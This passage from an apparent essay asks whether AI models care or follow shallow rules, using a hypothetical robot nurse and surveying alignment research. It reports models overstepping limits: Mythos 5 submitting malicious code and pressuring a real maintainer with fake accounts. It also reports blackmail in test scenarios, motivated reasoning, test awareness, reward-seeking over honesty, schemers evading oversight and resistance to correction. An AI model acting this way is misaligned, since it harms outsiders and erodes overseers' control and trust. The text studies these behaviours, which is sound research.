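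Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that safety training had changed the first few words of Llama-2 and Gemma models' replies a great deal and the rest very little, which makes the training's effect fragile.

Here the evidence favors a shallow rule about how to begin a response. The best alternative explanation is that the later words needed little change, because the original model had already learned from human writing that text opening with an apology and a refusal usually continues as a refusal. A small adjustment at the start could therefore direct a much more general ability. Qi and colleagues also note that safety may have other kinds of depth. The number of words affected doesn't measure how much of the model's processing is involved, or whether any of that processing concerns the people who might get hurt.

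Later work supports the idea that models represent more than appears in their output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, then reading the model's internal activity at that point. This activity distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further into the reply the marker was placed. The words that the model was generating gave a much weaker signal. In Yetman's terms, the model had information about the harm, but that information was not playing its proper role in producing the reply.

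Better training can extend the effect further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method of training a model in stages, measuring how strongly the tuned model suppresses each word of an unsafe reply. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th positions was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found was at least partly due to the training method and is not a fixed limit of such networks. But a model could still suppress unsafe words throughout a reply by applying the same narrow rule to each one.

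### Changes that spread

Rewriting the robot nurse's entry for the thunderstorm would leave every other entry unchanged, but training a language model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant put security flaws into the code without telling the user. The examples did not mention ethics. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, some of them recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

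The most informative part of the study was a control in which another copy of GPT-4o trained on the same kind of flawed code, but the users asked for it, for example for a computer security class. That copy did not turn malicious. The code was equally insecure, so the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant's attitude toward the user.

Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the change in models that had become malicious in this way. They also found an internal feature, which they called a toxic persona, that was active in text quoting villains. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious model behave better.

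These results strongly favor a general internal state over stored answers or narrow rules. Nobody trained the model on what to do as ruler of the world, and a rule about code would not have affected its answer to that question. But the state may be a role rather than a set of values. Since the feature also responds to fictional villains, fine-tuning may have taught the model which character to play. An actor who goes from playing a nurse to playing a murderer changes voice and manner but keeps the same personal concerns. These experiments can't show whether a language model has concerns apart from the character it plays.

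Other researchers have looked for traits directly. Runjin Chen and colleagues prompted small models in 2025 to show a trait, such as malice or a habit of flattering the user, and then to show its opposite. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in one case from its average in the other:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activity. Adding a multiple of v while the model answered new questions made it show the trait, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. How far the model's activity moved along v during fine-tuning also predicted how strongly the model would show the trait afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported similar directions for emotions in one of its Claude models. Strengthening the direction for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario.

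A direction like this looks like what functionalists found missing from the lookup table, a single state that contributes to many different actions. If a network can care at all, its caring probably involves something similar. The main reason for caution is that the direction may capture how people with the trait talk. A novelist also knows how desperate people talk and can use that knowledge in any scene without being desperate. Adding v also shows only what the activity does when researchers artificially increase it, which may differ from what normally drives the model. A direction for kindness could make every reply sound kind and still have no connection to whether Tom was better off.

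### Teaching reasons

If a model's kindness depends on general states, it may matter how developers instill them. They can show the model only examples of good conduct, or also teach it why that conduct is good. Researchers compared the two approaches in 2026, and the results so far favor teaching reasons.

Chloe Li and colleagues gave models documents explaining a set of values before fine-tuning the models on examples. In one experiment, the examples expressed only preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Models given documents that attributed these preferences to a love of America later expressed pro-American views on other subjects, while those given documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability generalized toward valuing affordability. The examples were compatible with both explanations, so the documents determined how the models generalized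 from them.

Anthropic reported something similar when it tried to stop Claude models from taking drastic steps, such as blackmail, in test scenarios. Training on examples of the model declining to take such steps in situations much like the test helped only a little. Training on examples that also explained the model's values and reasons helped much more. Training on thoughtful advice to users facing moral dilemmas also helped much more, though these conversations were very different from the test.

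If the models relied on stored answers or narrow rules, the examples closest to the test should have helped most, but the findings were the reverse. They fit a general state that reasons can shape. But text that gives reasons is also richer, and the models may learn more from it for that reason alone. The models may also have learned to recognize occasions for principled talk. Victor can also learn which reasons a principled person would give. For reasons to count in the way Arpaly requires, they have to move the model when it acts.

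### What a model says and what it does

Some of the most direct evidence on this point began with an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

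During the attack, the model had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained what it did. On long tasks the model works from a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 clarifications saying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on with the task, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

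After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it, just as Nora would stop pouring grapefruit juice once she knew it was dangerous for Tom. Clarifications alone made no difference, but adding the prohibition prevented most of the attacks. At least in this setting, the model's restraint depended more on an order than on whether someone would be harmed.

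Stored answers can't explain this conduct, because it involved long, improvised work. It fits a shallow mechanism in which the judgment "this would harm someone" governs replies to questions about harm but has little effect on anything else. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over to direct questions better than to long and difficult tasks. On Davidson's account, the model would have had a consideration against attacking, but this consideration didn't help cause what it did.

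The best rival explanation involves a general internal state directed at finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. In 90 percent of these answers it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers counted 15 types of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. People reason this way when they want something to be true, and people who care about others can talk themselves into harming them under pressure. The bad arguments therefore don't establish that the model had no concern for the maintainer. But the replays show that any such concern was too weak, or too poorly connected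 to the model's actions, to stop the model.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all made by Anthropic.

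The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
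| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted the attack would fail, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier. A test that recorded only delivery attempts would have scored the two models as equally safe, even though GPT-5.5, unlike Opus 5.5, sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders.

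However, the written reasons are themselves behavior and may not reflect what actually drives the model. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the task was a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, whereas the later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra is even harder to interpret, because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

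All these experiments involved hacking exercises with the safeguards switched off, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to details of how the models were trained. The results are good evidence that a model can give the right answer about harm and then ignore it during a hard task. They are much weaker evidence about how a chatbot will treat Tom, who usually isn't in the way of its task. A closer test would give the chatbot a long job, such as running his household on a tight budget, that it could finish sooner by neglecting him.

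## What the argument means for claims that a system is aligned

When a company calls its nursing robot aligned, it means roughly that the robot acts as people would want it to. Tom's family could take this in three ways:

- The robot behaved well in the situations the company tested.
- It would behave well in any situation.
- It behaves well because it cares about Tom.

Suppose four carers each do well in a month's trial: a robot with a total table; a robot with a partial table; cousin Victor, who wants the house; and Rosa, an old friend who loves Tom but faints at the sight of blood.

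| Carer | Behaved well in the trial | Would behave well in any situation | Behaves well out of care for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a total table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot with a partial table | Yes | No | No |
| Victor | Yes | No | No |
| Rosa | Yes | No | Yes |

Behaviorists would change the "No" in the top row, since they think the total lookup table does care, but they can accept the other rows. The trial can't distinguish the four, and Rosa's case shows that even real love doesn't guarantee good behavior everywhere.

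### If good behavior were certain

If somebody could prove that a robot would behave well in every situation, Tom would be as safe with a total lookup table as with Nora, and safer than with Rosa. Whether the robot cared would make no difference to his meals, tablets or chances of surviving a fire. Psychologism would then matter only for trust, credit and moral standing.

Tom could rely on the robot as he relies on a good elevator. But trusting a carer usually includes believing that they wish you well, and Tom would be wrong to believe that of the robot. If Arpaly is right, the robot would also deserve no praise for its perfect record.

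Moral standing concerns what people owe the robot. If it wants nothing, its owners can't frustrate its wishes by switching it off. According to *AI Wellbeing*, whether it wants anything depends on one's theory of desire. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system that cannot be conscious wants nothing. On what the paper calls the standard theory, desires depend on motivational structures and can exist without consciousness. Theories that consider only dispositions to act imply that some language-model systems already have desires, and some versions of interpretationism might even imply that thermometers do.

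### A thousand familiar tests

Testing can't make us certain that a system will behave well in every situation, because no list of tests includes them all. It can provide evidence about untested situations, and here the inner cause of good behavior matters for Tom's safety, because different causes lead to different behavior when something new happens.

Consider two explanations of a robot's good record. On the "stored answers" explanation, it has a partial table and falls back on the nearest entry when it has none that fits. On the "general concern" explanation, a single inner state tracks how Tom is doing and influences everything the robot does. The family thinks the two equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule tells them how to revise the odds after each test:

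new odds = old odds × P(result | general concern) / P(result | stored answers).

The fraction compares how probable the result was under each explanation. The numbers here are made up. On a familiar test, such as bringing soup or fetching a pillow, a robot with general concern passes 99.99 percent of the time and one with stored answers 99.98 percent. Each pass multiplies the odds of general concern by 0.9999 / 0.9998, or about 1.0001, and a thousand passes multiply them by about 1.105. On an unfamiliar test, such as a new drug that makes grapefruit dangerous, the pass rates are 90 percent and 30 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure divides them by 7.

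| Evidence | Odds of general concern to stored answers | Probability of general concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 familiar passes | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| The same, plus 1 unfamiliar pass | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| The same, plus 5 unfamiliar passes | 269 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 familiar passes, then 2 unfamiliar passes and 3 failures | 1 to 34 | 3% |

Before any tests, the probability that the robot will cope with the next new situation is 60 percent, the average of 90 and 30. Passing a thousand familiar tests raises it to 61.5 percent. It would take about 11,000 familiar passes to move the odds as far as a single unfamiliar one. Five unfamiliar passes would raise the probability to nearly 90 percent, and so would opening the robot and finding the general concern.

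The calculation treats the unfamiliar tests as independent. If all five involved drugs and grapefruit, a few extra entries could cover them all, and multiplying by 3 each time would exaggerate the evidence. The tests should differ from one another as well as from the training. One might involve a power cut, and another a visitor who asks the robot to keep a secret from Tom.

If two explanations make exactly the same predictions about every test, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if two hypotheses about a system agree on every situation in a test and disagree elsewhere, no test of that kind can tell them apart, however often one repeats it. The proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that such pairs exist. Santos-Grueiro defends this assumption by noting that many hypotheses about a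 system as complex as a language model will fit any finite set of observations.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The test uses 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge. One possible agent avoids lava, another relies on the guardrails, and a third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense but a risky shortcut where they are sparse. All three cross safely in every test. In ordinary use, only half the layouts have guardrails, and the last two agents no longer always cross safely. Testing another thousand layouts with guardrails would not distinguish the three agents, but testing one without guardrails might.

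Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing without those signs. A further result limits how large such differences can be:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the greatest possible difference between the probability of an action in testing and its probability in ordinary use, and I measures how much the system's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested. If I is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. Developers therefore have good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use, but they can't do this for situations nobody has foreseen, such as those involving a drug not yet invented.

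Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless. Tests can find failures and measure how well a system copes with known difficulties. They directly support only the most modest of the company's three claims.

### Several motives for the same behavior

The calculation left out Victor. As long as Tom's will stayed the same, Victor would pass the unfamiliar tests about as often as Nora, so passing them doesn't make her devotion more likely relative to his greed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI training, which strengthens whatever parts of a system's processing lead to rewarded behavior. Several quite different motivations can lead to that behavior.

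Suppose developers train Tom's chatbot entirely on users' ratings. The table shows how the model's main categories apply to this case and includes the motivation the developers hoped for.

| Motivation | Why it earns good ratings | What might happen after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting ratings, or something close to them | Ratings are the goal | It pleases whoever seems to be rating it |
| Wanting something else in the long run | Good ratings keep it in use | It seeks power and evades oversight when it can |
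| A bundle of narrow motivations | Each one works in some type of conversation | It depends on the bundle, and may be much like training |
| Wanting what is good for Tom | Users often like real help | It helps him even when he won't like the answer |

People who study AI risk call a system of the second kind a schemer. The bundle of narrow motivations is the nearest thing in the model to a partial lookup table. The post argues that training tends to work against such bundles, because a narrow motivation doesn't help in a new training task, while a general one already fits. But if developers give reward in only a handful of ways, one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

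If users rate flattery above honest advice, a chatbot that simply wants ratings will score higher than one that wants what is good for Tom. Training could still produce the second kind, because it never finds the best-scoring behavior exactly, and a model's earlier learning from human text also influences what it ends up wanting. The post compares this influence to the starting odds in Bayes' rule.

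Here "motivation" means a way of predicting what an AI will do, and the post makes no claim that anything shaped like a motivation exists inside. A footnote observes that any AI can be described as a bundle of motivations to do exactly what it does in each context, which is Shah's recipe again. The model is useful because its categories lead to different predictions. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), discusses systems that cheat on their training tasks. If a general desire for reward explains the cheating, a more capable system might find new and creative ways to get reward, including manipulating people. If a bundle of narrow motivations explains it, the system probably won't pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. The follow-up also acknowledges a large gap in the model, which leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects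 on them, and says this might turn out to be the main influence.

### Changing what the actions lead to

Nora and Victor differ in what would make them change their behavior. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

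In borderline cases, whether something counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy does not change.

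Like the thermostat, a robot with a partial table doesn't adapt. It keeps pouring the grapefruit juice after the doctor's warning, although its programmers would have written different entries if they had known about the drug. A robot with a total table stops pouring after the warning. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when someone tells them about a change, and by that standard the robot with the total table appears to be an agent too. Anyone who thinks this robot wants nothing will conclude that adapting is a sign of having goals, but that having goals takes more than adapting.

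The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. In the paper's example, a mouse on slippery ice walks toward some cheese. If the researchers make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse knows this, it stops adjusting its steps to the ice. So it wanted to reach that spot only to get the cheese. Tom's family could test his carers in the same way by arranging for the house to go to charity whatever happens and telling everyone. If Nora still changes his diet when the doctor's advice changes, his health matters to her for its own sake, at least as far as this test can show. Victor would stop making such changes. The perfect pretender, who would act like Nora in any circumstances, would still pass the test.

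Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did something like this with real language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether a model did what its developers intended or whatever it thought would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. Both motives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

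| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time under one belief and 13 percent under the other. Someone who saw only the 91 percent result would have called it honest. Højmark and colleagues didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might suspect a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

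These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe a product that people use. The invented documents also made honesty more prominent, which may be why both early copies broke the promise less often than the model had before training on them. The test doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But it does create a situation where the two explanations predict different things, which a thousand familiar tests do not.

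### What competence reveals

A system that copes with many new tasks must have learned something general. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agent takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. A goal can have several parts that the agent must complete in order, and the number of parts is its depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that anybody who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. More exactly, for the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, they can find an estimate P̂ with

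|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose Tom eats his soup on 80 percent of evenings, so P is 0.8, and a robot has a δ of 0.2. If the robot can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate is off by at most 0.2. At depth 101, it is off by at most about 0.06.

The proof extracts the probability from the agent's choices. An experimenter asks the robot to serve soup on ten evenings and lets it use its first action to bet on whether Tom will eat more than 7 bowls. The chance that he will is 68 percent, so a perfect robot bets that he will. If the dividing line is 8 instead, there is a 62 percent chance that Tom will eat at most 8 bowls, so the robot switches its bet. This switch shows that Tom eats about eight bowls in ten.

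The theorem covers simple worlds, with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe and rules that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to worlds that the agent sees only in part, to agents that act partly at random, and to agents that can achieve a much smaller set of goals. The theorem may also assume more competence than is necessary in practice. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals.

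A total table that took goals as inputs would satisfy the theorem, because its correct bets would reveal how often Tom eats his soup. The table would contain that information because the programmers needed it to write the entries. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model of the world. It doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. The theorem guarantees nothing about a partial table, which fails outside its entries. It also doesn't apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can do its job perfectly while revealing nothing about how its world works.

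None of this shows what the agent values. The experimenter supplies the goal, and the same agent would pursue a cruel one just as competently. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which works in the opposite direction, inferring an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of its world. This determines the goal fully only if one knows how the agent behaves in several different environments. So someone who wants to know what a carer values has to see the carer in varied circumstances, and the calculation with Bayes' rule supports the same conclusion.

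### The case for a system that wants nothing

So far, finding a general concern for Tom has counted as good news, but there is a serious argument on the other side. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah agrees that a very capable AI with slightly wrong values would be catastrophic if it pursues goals, but denies that this is true of every system that can be described as maximizing a utility function. Suppose the function scores acceptable histories 1 and all others 0, and someone scores one history wrongly. In Shah's example, the result might be that he needlessly stubs his toe.

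One advantage of a lookup table is that an error in one entry leaves every other entry unchanged, though a single bad entry, such as a wrong dose, could still be very harmful. If a capable robot instead had a single general concern that was slightly off, so that it valued Tom's comfort but not his knowing the truth, it would hide bad news from him whenever the truth would hurt, including in situations nobody had thought of. It might also keep away visitors who would tell him. And it might resist correction, since valuing his comfort less would lead it to make him less comfortable, whereas a lookup table would do nothing to stop its programmers from editing it.

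Some researchers therefore propose building AI without goals of its own. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive systems that only make predictions. One reader of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggested that systems not mainly driven by goals could help defend people against goal-driven ones, and might be easier to align. Another replied that humans aren't safe agents either. An obedient AI could change people's circumstances so quickly that their own judgment became unreliable, and its makers could blame the people for what went wrong. People will also be tempted to build goal-directed systems because they get more done, and their rivals will feel pressure to do the same.

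The argument for a system that wants nothing is strongest for jobs where people can foresee nearly everything. A pill dispenser that wanted Tom to be well would be worse than one that released two tablets at eight o'clock. The argument is weaker for a nurse who has to care for Tom for ten years, because nobody can write a complete table, and a partial one will sometimes make mistakes like pouring the juice. A system can be good at new situations without having goals of its own. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, pursue whatever goal someone gives them. But then the quality of Tom's care depends on whoever gives the goals.

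### Looking inside without a theory of caring

If several motives fit a system's behavior, the obvious way to tell them apart is to look inside the system. One objection is that this can't settle whether the system cares until someone establishes which inner state counts as caring, and philosophers disagree about that. A hedonic theorist would look for a disposition to feel pleasure, while most functionalists would look for a state that combines with beliefs to produce action.

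Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the problem is practical as well as philosophical. Researchers can often tell which concepts are active in a network, but "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. Finding a complete thought isn't enough to settle what a system aims to do either, because the system might represent "Tom is in pain" as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers adds that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of what gives a physical or computational state its content, and that it isn't obvious one is possible.

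He also suggests that researchers can avoid some of these problems by speaking of "goals" and "models" instead of "desires" and "beliefs", which would suggest a mind. In this thinner sense, even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. Partial theories that work for certain systems or certain states would still be useful. For example, one test of whether a system has a goal is whether it acts in ways that would achieve that goal if its model of the world were accurate.

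Predicting behavior may need even less. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts, and the researchers made the inputs unfamiliar with changes such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They already knew which internal states determined the model's answers on familiar prompts. They copied those states from the new prompt into the model's processing of familiar ones and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was right. Across five tasks, this method beat earlier ones by an average of 13.84 percent on a standard measure of how reliably a method ranks right answers above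 wrong ones.

The researchers didn't have to decide whether the model understood prices. They knew what a correct answer was and had a description of a procedure that would reach it, but no one has a similar description of what looking after Tom consists of. Questions about motives also require distinguishing goals from beliefs. Suppose engineers find a state in the chatbot that grows stronger whenever Tom is in pain. To predict what the chatbot will do, they need to know whether the state leads it to relieve the pain or to keep him talking. They can test this by strengthening the state when relief would end the conversation and watching what the chatbot does. They could learn enough to decide whether it should manage his tablets, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it cared.
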